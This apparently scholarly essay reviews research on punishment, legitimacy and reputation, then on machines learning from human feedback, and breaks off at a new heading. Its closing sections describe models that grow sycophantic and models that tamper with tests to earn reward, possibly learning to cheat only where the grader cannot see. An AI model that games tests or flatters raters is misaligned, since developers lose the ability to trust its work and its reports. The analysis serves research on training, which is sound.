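Legitimacy is a punisher's perceived right to be obeyed, and people grant it to punishers who seem impartial, unselfish and well-meaning. It could make punishment partly self-sustaining. If a legitimate authority punishes wrong acts, people learn the norm and think more highly of the authority, so they break fewer rules and need less punishment. The reverse happens with Omar, who gets another reason to ignore the authority each time it punishes an act he thinks is harmless.

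Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, tested whether this loss of respect extends to other laws. In their first experiment, 528 Americans read about a man who protested peacefully in a park with a megaphone. The police fined him $1,000 and gave him 100 hours of community service. Half the participants read that he was protesting against government corruption, and the rest that he was protesting against laws that ban cruelty to animals. On seven-point scales, the corruption group rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15, while the other group rated it at 4.50. The corruption group also said they would be less willing to obey the same police in future (4.78 versus 5.49).

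The first group may have imagined that these police would enforce other bad laws. In a second experiment, participants therefore learned that the police were introducing a specific rule closing the park at night. The group who sympathised with the protest were still less willing to comply, though the difference shrank to less than half a point. These results are consistent with the joint inference model, in which punishing a harmless act damages the punisher's reputation.

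The next three experiments also gave the police a reputation for being either open and fair or corrupt and biased. Many psychologists think fair procedures are the main source of legitimacy, but they already knew of an exception. In a national survey experiment on abortion that Alam and Rai describe, giving people a say in the decision increased legitimacy only among those without strong moral convictions on the issue. Those with strong convictions judged the Supreme Court by whether it had ruled their way.

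The police's reputation affected their legitimacy in all three experiments, but less than participants' agreement with John did, and reputation had no detectable effect on willingness to obey. One experiment used 272 participants with criminal records, who might have been expected to care more about police fairness, but the pattern was the same. In the last experiment, with 517 participants, the issue was milder. John handed out fliers without a permit, either asking people not to litter or arguing that they should be free to. Agreement with him still reduced the police's legitimacy, from 4.50 to 3.36.

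Alam and Rai conclude that punishing an act people approve of makes the authority seem less legitimate, and that people obey less as a result. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but the third experiment gives a reason to doubt it. A good reputation raised the legitimacy of the police by about 0.6 points, and in the same data each extra point of legitimacy went with about half a point more willingness to obey. If legitimacy caused that willingness, it should have risen by about 0.3 points with a good reputation, but it did not rise at all. In the last two experiments, the effect was too uncertain to rule out an increase of that size. Perhaps people who are angry about a particular punishment rate the police low on everything, in which case the low legitimacy ratings result from anger and are not the reason for disobedience.

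They also argue that the flier experiment counts against the joint inference model. They interpret the model as predicting that a punisher's reputation matters more when people have weaker opinions about the act, but agreement with John outweighed reputation even on a minor issue. *The Limits of Legitimacy* reports a related result, that a punisher's legitimacy had only a mixed effect on how people judged the punished act.

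This challenge is reasonable but does not yet refute the model. Alam and Rai acknowledge that even in the last experiment, changing the fliers affected people's opinion of John's act more than changing the police's reputation affected their opinion of the police. The model also does not imply that a good reputation will survive a $500 fine for asking people not to litter, since such a disproportionate penalty is itself strong evidence about the police. Reputation made a large difference to what people thought of daxing, which they knew nothing about, but most Americans had probably already made up their minds about littering. A direct test would keep the act and the penalty the same, vary only how sure people are that the act is wrong, and see whether the punisher's reputation matters more to those who are unsure.

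## How punishers choose when others are watching

Punishers usually know that onlookers are judging them too, and some consider this when deciding what to do. Suppose Leila sees a man push in front of an old woman in a bus queue and tells him to go to the back. He might swear at her, and she won't board any sooner. But the others in the queue have learned something about her, and one of them may be a neighbour deciding whom to trust with a spare key.

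### Why punishing a stranger can show trustworthiness

Leila's rebuke is a third-party punishment, because the man's act did not affect her. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that such punishments can benefit punishers by showing that they are not selfish. The signal is convincing only if trustworthy people usually give up less to send it than cheats do.

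Trustworthy people might lose less by punishing, for two reasons. Where people return favors, trustworthy people benefit, and so do those who punish to protect others, because the victim or a leader may reward them. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

In their model, a Signaller decides whether to punish, and a Chooser then decides whether to accept her as a partner. Suppose that 50 of 100 Signallers are trustworthy and the rest are cheats, and that a Chooser gains 1 from each trustworthy partner and loses 2 to each cheat. Twenty of the trustworthy Signallers, but only five of the cheats, lose little enough by punishing for it to be worthwhile. A Chooser who accepted all 100 would lose 50, while one who accepted only the punishers would gain 20 − 10 = 10. Choosers should therefore insist on punishment, and Signallers who lose little by punishing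 should punish.

Now suppose that Signallers can also make a sacrifice to help a stranger, and that this sacrifice is small for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of cheats, regardless of how much they would sacrifice to punish. Those who punish but don't help include, on average, four trustworthy people and 4.5 cheats, so accepting them loses 5. Those who help but don't punish include 24 trustworthy people and 4.5 cheats, so accepting them gains 15. Choosers should therefore judge Signallers only by whether they help, so punishing no longer earns anyone a partner.

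Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with about 1,200 pairs. In the first stage, one person decided whether to share money with another, and an uninvolved person could pay to punish a refusal. The Signaller was either the person deciding whether to share, the potential punisher, or each in turn with different people. The Chooser, who knew what the Signaller had done, then decided how much money to send her. The researchers tripled that amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

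| | Signaller could only punish | Signaller could only help | Signaller could do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | – | 30% |
| Signallers who helped | – | 81% | 82% |
| Extra share Choosers sent to punishers | 16 points | – | 4 points |
| Extra share Choosers sent to helpers | – | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra share punishers returned | 8 points | – | None |
| Extra share helpers returned | – | 25 points | 22 points |

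Choosers were right to trust punishers more when they knew nothing else about them, and to pay little attention to punishment once they could see who had helped. Fear of punishers probably wasn't the only reason Choosers sent them more. In a second experiment, Choosers again sent punishers 16 points more in this trust game, but only 3 points more in an ultimatum game, where a Signaller could retaliate against a low offer by rejecting it.

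The results don't show why punishers were more trustworthy. In the model, the reason is that punishing costs some people less than others, but the experiment did not vary those costs. Perhaps some people care about fairness, and so both punish selfishness and return money. Punishment would then still be a sign of trustworthiness, but differences in cost would not be needed to explain why.

*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) also reports 24 studies, with more than 21,000 participants, in which people saw those who compensated victims as better partners than those who punished. Even punitive observers preferred the compensators.

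### Adding an observer to the decision

Costly signalling explains how a habit of punishing could pay in the long run, but not how Leila makes up her mind at the bus stop. In 2022, Radkani and colleagues proposed a model of that decision, which they call rational communicative social action. It begins with a base punisher, who considers only the direct consequences of an action *a*:

U_base(a) = α_self × U_self(a) + α_social × U_social(a) + α_target × U_target(a)

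Each α is how much the punisher cares about a consequence, and a softmax rule turns utilities into choices, as in the later model of how observers judge authorities. U_social is the good an action does by improving people's future behaviour, and the later model does not include it.

The communicative punisher imagines an observer inferring her motives from her choice, and adds a term for the impression she would make:

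U_comm(a) = U_base(a) + α_reputation × P(impression | a)

If she wants to look unselfish, P(impression | a) is the probability the observer would assign to her having a low α_self after seeing her do *a*. The constant α_reputation is how much she values the observer's opinion.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates a surprising consequence of the model. Suppose the observer thinks that half of people are unselfish, with an α_self of 0.5, and half are selfish, with an α_self of 2. For both groups, punishing has a combined value of 1, before counting the punisher's own gains or losses, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Leila is unselfish, and her α_reputation is 5 in the last column.

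| What Leila gets for punishing | Looks unselfish if she punishes | Looks unselfish if she doesn't | Chance she punishes, ignoring the observer | Chance she punishes, valuing the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 10 | 100% | 50% | 2% | 19% |
| Loses 1 | 70% | 34% | 62% | 91% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Gains 1 | 46% | 79% | 82% | 46% |
| Gains 10 | 50% | 100% | 99.8% | 97% |

When punishing is free, selfish and unselfish people do it equally often, so observers learn nothing about Leila's selfishness from seeing her punish. When it costs 1, only 27% of selfish people would punish, against 62% of unselfish ones. Punishing then makes her look much less selfish, and the better impression is worth more to her than the cost. If she is paid 1 to punish, doing so makes her look more selfish, because selfish people rarely turn the payment down. Someone who wants to look unselfish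 may therefore punish more when the cost is higher, and less when they are paid to do it.

This holds only when costs and payments are moderate. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so a good impression is never worth more than α_reputation. Costs and payments have no such limit, so Leila will accept a large enough payment and refuse a large enough cost.

The imagined observer is also rather naive, since he assumes everyone is a base punisher. If he knew that people punish to impress him, he would be less impressed when someone made a sacrifice to punish, because a selfish person who badly wanted a good reputation might make the same sacrifice. Radkani and colleagues leave out this further step of reasoning.

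### What an audience changes

The model is consistent with experiments showing that people punish more when someone who matters to them can see it. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022), 902 people each had 50 cents and learned how they could respond if a stranger kept 45 of 50 cents and gave five to someone else. About half could spend up to 45 cents to punish the stranger, who lost a cent for each cent spent. The others could give money to the victim at the same rate. Each might later play a trust game with a new partner.

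Spending on punishment rose by about 5 cents when the future partner would see it, and by about 8 cents when the partner would also use it to choose between two people. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that people competed by punishing more. This fits the model less well, because under the model people should care more about an observer's opinion when the observer can reject them. But being chosen may have been worth too little to compete for, since the partner could choose someone and then send them no money.

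People spent an average of 9 cents on punishing and 16 cents on helping. When two candidates had spent different amounts, partners chose the one who had spent more in 63 of 65 cases for helping but only 36 of 56 for punishing. People who didn't help were less trustworthy than people who didn't punish. Leila would therefore lose little by staying silent, but she might lose a lot if the old woman dropped her shopping and Leila didn't pick it up.

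The model also reproduces the drop in punishment when people can help first. An observer who has seen Leila help at a cost of 1 already thinks there is a 70% chance that she is unselfish. Punishing at the same cost then improves her image by 30 percentage points compared with doing nothing, down from 36 points without the earlier help. Radkani and colleagues compared the model with two experiments by Jordan and Rand, in which 83% of people helped when a future partner would see it and 65% did otherwise.

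*Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) found that the chance to help also affects outrage and punishment when nobody will know how people respond. In seven anonymous experiments with 8,440 participants, people read about someone who refused to share money with a stranger. Their outrage averaged 35 on a scale of 0 to 100 when they had no chance to share money themselves, and 30 when they did. In four further analyses of costly punishment, with 6,076 participants in all, people also punished more when they could not share.

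Jordan and Rand think that people usually behave as if their reputation is at stake because checking whether it is takes effort. If this is a habit, it should be strongest in people who deliberate less, and it was in the anonymous punishment experiments. When reputation was at stake, people who deliberate less were no more sensitive than others to the chance to help. Their account explains anonymous punishment better than a general appeal to habit does, because it predicts who will punish and when.

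Reduced outrage after sharing money doesn't show whose opinion people had in mind. In one experiment, participants said they were more concerned about seeming good to themselves than to others (3.4 versus 2.9 on a seven-point scale). Someone who has just shared money may feel less need to prove to herself that she is good, and that would also reduce her outrage.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) ran a similar game with agents built on the language model GPT-4o. The agents punished less when their choice was private, but still fairly often. They behaved like people only after the researchers gave them different personalities and prompted them to think about their partners. Without the personalities, every agent punished. The original study may be in GPT-4o's training data, so the agents' similarity to people is weak evidence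 about human motives.

### Paying people to punish

The prediction about payment has the most direct support. In *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (2022), Tage Rai reports four experiments with 1,495 American adults. In a game played for real money, offering people a bonus for punishing an unfair division nearly halved their willingness to do it. Radkani and colleagues describe another of the experiments, in which participants imagined a chance to punish a co-worker for insider trading. A small reward made them less willing to punish than no reward did, but a very large one restored their willingness.

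Rai also found that participants' willingness to punish for a bonus recovered when they learned that paid punishment would still signal virtue. This suggests that they were worried about how being paid to punish would look, not that they found the bonus insulting or thought it made the job seem unpleasant.

The simulations reproduce the direction of all these results, but this is only modest support for the model. Radkani and colleagues chose its parameters to illustrate the patterns rather than fitting them to the data. They used a low α_reputation for Rai's money game, where he had specified no audience, and a high one for the co-workers. A model with so much freedom could have matched many other results. Radkani and colleagues also found no experiment that varied only the cost of punishing, so the prediction that people will punish more when punishing costs more remains untested.

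### Teaching a norm or guarding a reputation

Leila's audience probably agrees that pushing in is wrong, but judges and university leaders often face a public that disagrees about whether an act is wrong. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the 2022 model to such cases. It distinguishes an authority who wants to change the audience's moral beliefs from one who wants to be seen as having good character.

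The two can want opposite things. Suppose 70% of a town think, like Omar, that an act is probably harmless, and 30% think, like Ruth, that it is probably wrong. Nobody knows whether the authority is just or indiscriminate. If people reason as Omar and Ruth did, their average beliefs will be:

| | If the authority punishes | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the act is wrong | 43% | 27% |
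| Probability that the authority is just | 37% | 51% |

An authority who wants to teach the town that the act is wrong should punish it, while one who wants to seem just should not. If the proportions were reversed, both would punish. But the authority who wants to teach may regret ignoring reputation, because people who have stopped trusting an authority learn less from its next punishment.

The extension consists of simulations run to generate predictions for future experiments, so it does not show that real authorities reason this way. There is some evidence that divided audiences change how people behave in public. In *Divided We Act* (Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues, 2026), 2,400 Americans divided money between recipients with opposing politics, and partisan observers could punish the divisions made in public. The more polarised the observers were, the less equal the public divisions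 became, because participants correctly expected punishment even for being fair. But these participants were the potential targets of punishment, so the experiment doesn't test how an authority would choose.

### Blame as a signal

Shoemaker and Vargas (2019) argue in *Moral torch fishing* that all forms of blame share a function, which is to signal the blamer's commitment to a set of norms. An angry speech and a cold silence can both send this signal. Philosophers usually explain blame by its content instead, for example as a kind of anger or as a judgment that someone did wrong. Such theories have trouble with cases that lack the content they require, such as a mother who blames her son without being angry.

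One objection is that people often blame in private. A woman who silently blames her dead father signals nothing to anyone. A defender could reply that a thing can have a function without always performing it, just as a smoke alarm in an empty house is still for warning people. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory less informative. The theory may explain why people have a practice of blaming, but it doesn't explain what makes the woman's silent thought blame and not just a sad memory.

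Another difficulty is that blame is easy to fake. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* points out that expressions of praise and blame are often what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that people can send with little or no sacrifice. A cheat can denounce cheating as loudly as anyone. Piovarchy, in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, suggests how blame can still be a useful signal. Hypocrites blame others for breaking norms to which they are not sufficiently committed themselves, and people object because unchecked hypocrisy would make blame less reliable. Hypocrites therefore face a penalty if they are exposed. This explains well why people resent a hypocrite's accusation even when it is true, but the penalty works only where people can find out how the accuser behaves.

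### When showing virtue spoils the message

A punisher who wants to look good can still be a useful source of information about norms. If Leila rebukes the man only to impress the queue, she must think the queue disapproves of pushing in, which is what a newcomer to the town needs to know. Her rebuke is fairly good evidence of the norm, though weak evidence of her own opinion. If everyone in the queue is trying to impress the others, the newcomer will be right that people enforce the rule but may be wrong that they believe in it.

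This distinction helps with a dispute about virtue signalling, the use of moral talk to improve one's reputation. According to Flowerree and Satta's *Virtue Signaling and Moral Discourse*, Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke argue that virtue signalling damages moral discussion, while Neil Levy and Evan Westra think it can be harmless or even useful. Westra's *Virtue signaling and moral progress* argues that it can change what people expect of one another and so motivate them to behave better where argument alone has failed. This could happen even if the speakers are vain, since listeners only need to learn what others will approve of. The speakers' vanity matters more when listeners want to know whether an act is wrong, or how wrong it is.

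An audience can lead people to punish more harshly or more mildly than they think an offence deserves. Batistoni and colleagues found that participants paid to punish the same offence more harshly when a future partner was watching. Onlookers who judge an offence by its punishment would then think it worse than the punisher does. But a harsh punishment may also make the punisher look selfish or callous, as Radkani and colleagues note, so a manager who wants to seem kind might give a mild rebuke for something he considers serious.

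A punisher's profit can undermine the message of a punishment more, as the self-interested fees did in Nosenzo and colleagues' game. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave players $20 to keep or split equally with a stranger. About 58% split it with no punisher and 59% with an unpaid one, but only 49% did when the punisher would earn a bonus for punishing.

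Incentives alone should not have made people share less when punishers were paid. In a repeated version of the game, paid punishers penalised 72% of selfish choices and 23% of fair ones, while unpaid punishers penalised 51% and 8%. With a $10 penalty, keeping the money was therefore worth about $5.10 more than sharing it when the punisher was paid, and $5.70 more when the punisher was unpaid. Payment made selfishness slightly less profitable, but people still shared less, even before anyone had punished them.

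Players may have concluded that the game was about making money. Of people who imagined playing with a paid punisher, 72% thought so, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. Or players may have feared that a paid punisher would take their money even if they shared. Another experiment tried to remove this fear by programming the punisher to penalise every selfish choice and no fair ones. The gap between paid and unpaid punishers remained after eight rounds, but fear could still explain it, because players who never shared had no chance to discover that sharing was safe. When the rules allowed punishers to penalise only selfish choices, payment did little or no harm. That change removed the fear but also made the norm clearer, and Alam and Rai acknowledge that they have not separated the two effects.

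People who stood to gain from sharing did not foresee these effects. Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose what kind of punisher their partner would face, and told them to maximise their own earnings. The most popular choice, made by 42.5%, was a paid punisher. That choice would earn them $4.87 on average, about a dollar less than choosing no punisher.

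## Machines that learn from a teacher's corrections

When a manager rebukes an employee, the employee works out what the manager meant. The designers of a learning machine have to decide much of how it will interpret feedback in advance. They write an update rule, which determines how a "good", a "no" or a silence changes the machine's behaviour, and every such rule assumes something about what teachers mean. Researchers developed the main rules before 2025, mostly with games and small robots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers working on language models have returned to the same questions about how to interpret feedback.

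### Praise as a judgement of value

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, in which a machine learns to predict its teacher's feedback. In each situation *s*, it takes the action *a* with the highest predicted feedback, Ĥ(s, a). When the teacher responds with feedback *h*, it corrects the prediction:

w ← w + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × φ(s, a)

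Here φ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and w is a list of weights. The machine multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get its prediction. The step size α sets how far one response moves the weights. If the teacher is more pleased than the machine predicted, the machine raises its prediction for that action and similar ones.

TAMER chooses actions based only on the response it predicts the teacher will give next. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the machine doesn't need to add up future praise. It therefore has no incentive to exploit positive reward cycles. TAMER also ignores silence, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or gone away satisfied.

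Nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while an earlier learning program needed 120 games to reach 50. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

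### Praise as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever the machine takes it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. On its first two walks, the dog either crossed the green tiles, avoided them by a longer route than necessary, or took the best route. On its third walk, it always took the longer route that avoided the tiles.

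Participants rated the first step of the third walk on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been crossing the green tiles, −18.3 if it had already been taking the long route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. The step was the same in all three cases, so people were responding partly to whether the dog had improved.

Computer scientists have a measure of improvement called the advantage:

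A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the machine takes action *a* now and then behaves as usual. V(s) is how well they will go if it behaves as usual from the start. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner called COACH, which treats feedback *f* as an estimate of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The numbers θ determine π(a | s), the chance that the machine takes action *a* in situation *s*. The symbol ∇ is the direction of change in θ that raises this chance fastest. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage.

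The two rules treat faint praise differently. Suppose a trainer wants a delivery robot to wait at kerbs. She gives it +4 for waiting and then, seeing that it has learned to wait, +1 twice. A TAMER robot starts by predicting feedback of 2.5 for waiting and 2 for driving on, and moves its prediction halfway towards each response. A COACH robot starts by waiting 60% of the time, with a step size of 0.25 and one adjustable preference for each action.

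| Feedback for waiting | TAMER's prediction for waiting | COACH's chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.5 | 60% |
| +4 | 3.25 | 77% |
| +1 | 2.13 | 79% |
| +1 | 1.56 | 81% |

The second +1 is less praise than the TAMER robot predicted for waiting, so the robot lowers that prediction. It now predicts more praise for driving on, and it drives into the road. The COACH robot becomes steadily more likely to wait.

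MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure in a real robot. They used many quick rewards to train a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for staying still, and it then moved forward.

COACH also explains why teachers in the virtual dog experiments praised correct steps less as the dogs improved. Once an action is a habit, taking it again is no better than usual, so its advantage is close to zero. One weakness of COACH is that it makes an action more likely even when a trainer gives mild praise to mean "not bad, but try something else".

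The robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried to teach it with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. This is weak evidence about ordinary teachers, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used methods that suit COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a successor to COACH that accepts only −1, 0 or 1 as feedback, so the teacher decides the direction of each change but not its size.

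### Silence from a teacher whose habits are known

TAMER, COACH and the action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues described all learn nothing from a teacher's silence. But if a dog trainer gives a treat for every correct response, the dog can infer from a missing treat that its response was wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, designed a learner called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) that can make this kind of inference.

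SABL assumes that a teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent about a fraction μ₊ of the actions she thinks are right and a fraction μ₋ of those she thinks are wrong. The chance of each response is then:

| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

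The update is Bayes' rule again, applied to each action that might be the right one in that situation:

new P(action is right) ∝ P(response | action is right) × old P(action is right)

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the learner thinks an action is as likely to be right as wrong. If the teacher rewards 90% of the actions she approves of but punishes only 10% of those she disapproves of, her silence lowers the probability that the action is right from 50% to 14%. If those two rates are swapped, her silence raises it to 86%. If she is equally likely to stay silent whether she approves or disapproves, her silence leaves it at 50%.

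A reward, by contrast, multiplies the odds that the action is right by 19 for all three teachers, because the μ terms cancel. A learner who doesn't know a teacher's habits can therefore interpret her explicit feedback but not her silence. An extended version, I-SABL, infers the habits during training. If explicit rewards have already established that an action is right, the learner can estimate them by counting how often the teacher says nothing about it.

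Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase away rats arriving from 12 directions. In 125 of 227 sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves but ignored most mistakes. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and relied mainly on punishment in only six. A version of the learning program SABL that ignored silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as a numerical reward. In a second study, I-SABL, which also learned from silence, learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence.

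The first comparison shows the benefit of treating feedback as a judgment rather than a quantity, and the second shows the benefit of also learning from the teacher's silence. The second benefit is probably smaller with most teachers, because the researchers had recruited experienced dog trainers, who often avoid punishment, whereas paid online workers who trained the same dog usually responded to both right and wrong moves.

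Misjudging a teacher's habits can do more harm than ignoring them. In simulations with a teacher who mostly gave rewards, I-SABL needed about 69 actions to identify the right behaviour, and a learner that ignored silence needed about 153. A learner that wrongly expected mostly punishments took each silence as approval and usually failed to learn the task. Real teachers also change their habits, and SABL cannot represent such changes. One participant rewarded every correct move at first and then only some of them, so silence gradually stopped indicating a mistake.

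### Corrections as evidence about goals

A robot that knows only which actions its teacher liked has little to go on in a new situation. If it knows what she wants, it can work out what to do there. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to infer goals from many kinds of behaviour, including corrections, instructions, rewards and switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice between options, which the person makes more or less sensibly given her goal:

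P(correction | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the correction under that goal)

This is the softmax rule from Radkani and colleagues' model of punishers, and β again sets how reliably the person picks the best option. To apply the rule, the robot needs to know which options the person had and what the robot would have done in response to each.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off instead of letting it carry on. Crossing is worth −3 to her if she wants to protect the rug and 1 if she doesn't care about it, while stopping is worth −1 in both cases. With β at 1, she would switch the robot off 88% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. If the robot initially gave the two cases equal probability, it should now put the probability that she wants to protect the rug at 88%, and it should also avoid the rug in the next room.

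Punishment fits the same rule. Jeon and colleagues interpret −1 as a statement that the person would have preferred whatever she expected the robot to do, whereas a naive learner would treat it as a quantity to avoid. Their interpretation builds in COACH's insight that people judge a machine against their expectations, but it requires the robot to guess what those expectations were.

The options a person passed over can also be informative. The owner could have nudged the vacuum cleaner around the rug or told it to avoid the rug. If those were easy and she switched it off anyway, perhaps she objected to more than its route. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of correction a meta-choice, and suggest that robots should learn from it. But they warn that a robot can be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. If the owner's phone rang and she was choosing between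 noise and quiet, the robot will wrongly learn a rule about rugs.

### A push on a robot's arm

Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while someone pushes, then go back to their planned path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so their robot uses the push to revise its goal. The paper extends work that Bajcsy and others presented in 2017.

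The robot scores a path by features such as how close it stays to the table and how upright it keeps a cup. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the highest total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and takes the result, ξ_h, to be closer to what the person wants than its own plan, ξ_r. It then changes its weights θ:

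θ ← θ + α × (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Φ sums each feature over a whole path, so any feature that the push increased gains weight. Losey and colleagues derive this rule as an approximation to Bayesian inference about the goal, using an exponential choice rule like Jeon and colleagues'. The robot has learned a goal and not just a new path, so if someone pushes its arm down towards one table, the arm also comes closer to the next one.

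In a first study, ten people corrected a robot arm carrying a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table or over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it gave way without learning. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood what they wanted, the learning robot scored 5.1 and the other 1.7. But participants didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One said it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

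A push usually changes more than the person intended. Suppose someone pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. The basic rule changes the weights for both height and tilt, so the person may then have to correct the tilt. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that adjusts only the weight for the feature the push changed most. In simulations with a clumsy user, this reduced the average number of moments when the user had to intervene from 5.2 to 3.6.

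Twelve people then tried both rules. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, the robot ended closer to the right goal if it changed one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, there was no clear overall difference, though the robot learned the height more accurately with the basic rule. Assuming that people mean only one thing at a time seems to help mainly when there is a lot to correct. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes together, since a later push may show what an earlier one was for.

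These studies show that people can teach a robot this way, but most participants had technical backgrounds and the researchers told them which goal to teach. A person at home might push the arm aside just to reach the salt, and the robot would treat the push as a correction to how it carries cups.

### Learners that expect too much of a teacher

A machine can also go wrong by assuming that a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes that people simply act on their goals, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they choose their actions to inform it.

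In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose it initially considers both answers equally likely, and that someone who doesn't mind the grass is equally likely to use either route. After seeing her take the pavement, the literal robot thinks there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed. The pedagogic robot concludes that grass is forbidden, because it assumes she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. If she was only walking to the shops, her route doesn't justify that conclusion.

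The literal robot can also be mistaken, because it misses hints that a real teacher gives. But Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching. This is because a person who is trying to teach a literal robot does at least as well with it as a person who isn't trying, and for a person who isn't trying, the literal robot is the best possible partner.

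They then used data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Half knew that a learner would see what they did. The robots had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot paired with people who were not teaching did worse than the literal robot paired with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when both were paired with people who were trying to teach, though this difference could be due to chance.

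Part of the reason is that people vary in how they teach. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this much variation reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. Variation doesn't explain the whole gap, and giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals.

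These people were giving demonstrations, not corrections, so the result may not carry over to punishment. It also doesn't support treating feedback as a reward to collect, because the literal robot still infers what people want from their behaviour. It treats that behaviour as a natural sign in Grice's sense, not as a message.

### What a rating leaves out

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question. Jeon and colleagues treat such a comparison as the most obvious case of their rule. If r(A) is how good answer A is by the rater's standards, then:

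P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) ÷ [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

With β at 1, a rater chooses an answer that is one point better about 73% of the time. In the original form of preference training, developers fit a scoring function *r* to many such choices and then train the model to write answers that score highly. This combines the two ways of treating feedback that Ho and colleagues set out to distinguish. Developers use the choices as evidence to estimate *r*, then treat the score as a quantity to maximise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the model on the choices without a separate scoring function but makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

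The formula treats raters' mistakes as random, and random mistakes cancel out over many ratings. But if raters consistently prefer answers that flatter them, those mistakes don't cancel, and *r* partly measures flattery. A model trained on that score may become sycophantic even though no rater wanted it to.

A rating also does not include a reason. Suppose a rater rejects a reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and the reply is also curt and has no headings. She may have rejected it for the error, the curtness or the lack of headings. Developers can find out which only by collecting pairs of answers that don't combine these faults, such as a curt answer with the right dose and a friendly one with the wrong dose. Molnar and colleagues found that many people would give up part of a punishment in order to explain it, but a rater who can only click on the better answer has no way to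 explain her choice.

Penalties have the same problem. Developers often ask models to write code that passes a set of tests. A model may tamper with the tests instead, which is a form of reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task). If the developers penalise the tampering, training makes that output less likely in that situation. The model might generalise from the penalty to "don't cheat", "don't touch the test files" or "don't cheat where the grader can see it". The penalty is equally consistent with all three, much as the toddler whose mother punished him for climbing on a chair could have concluded that he needed a different chair.

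### Asking for the bad behaviour

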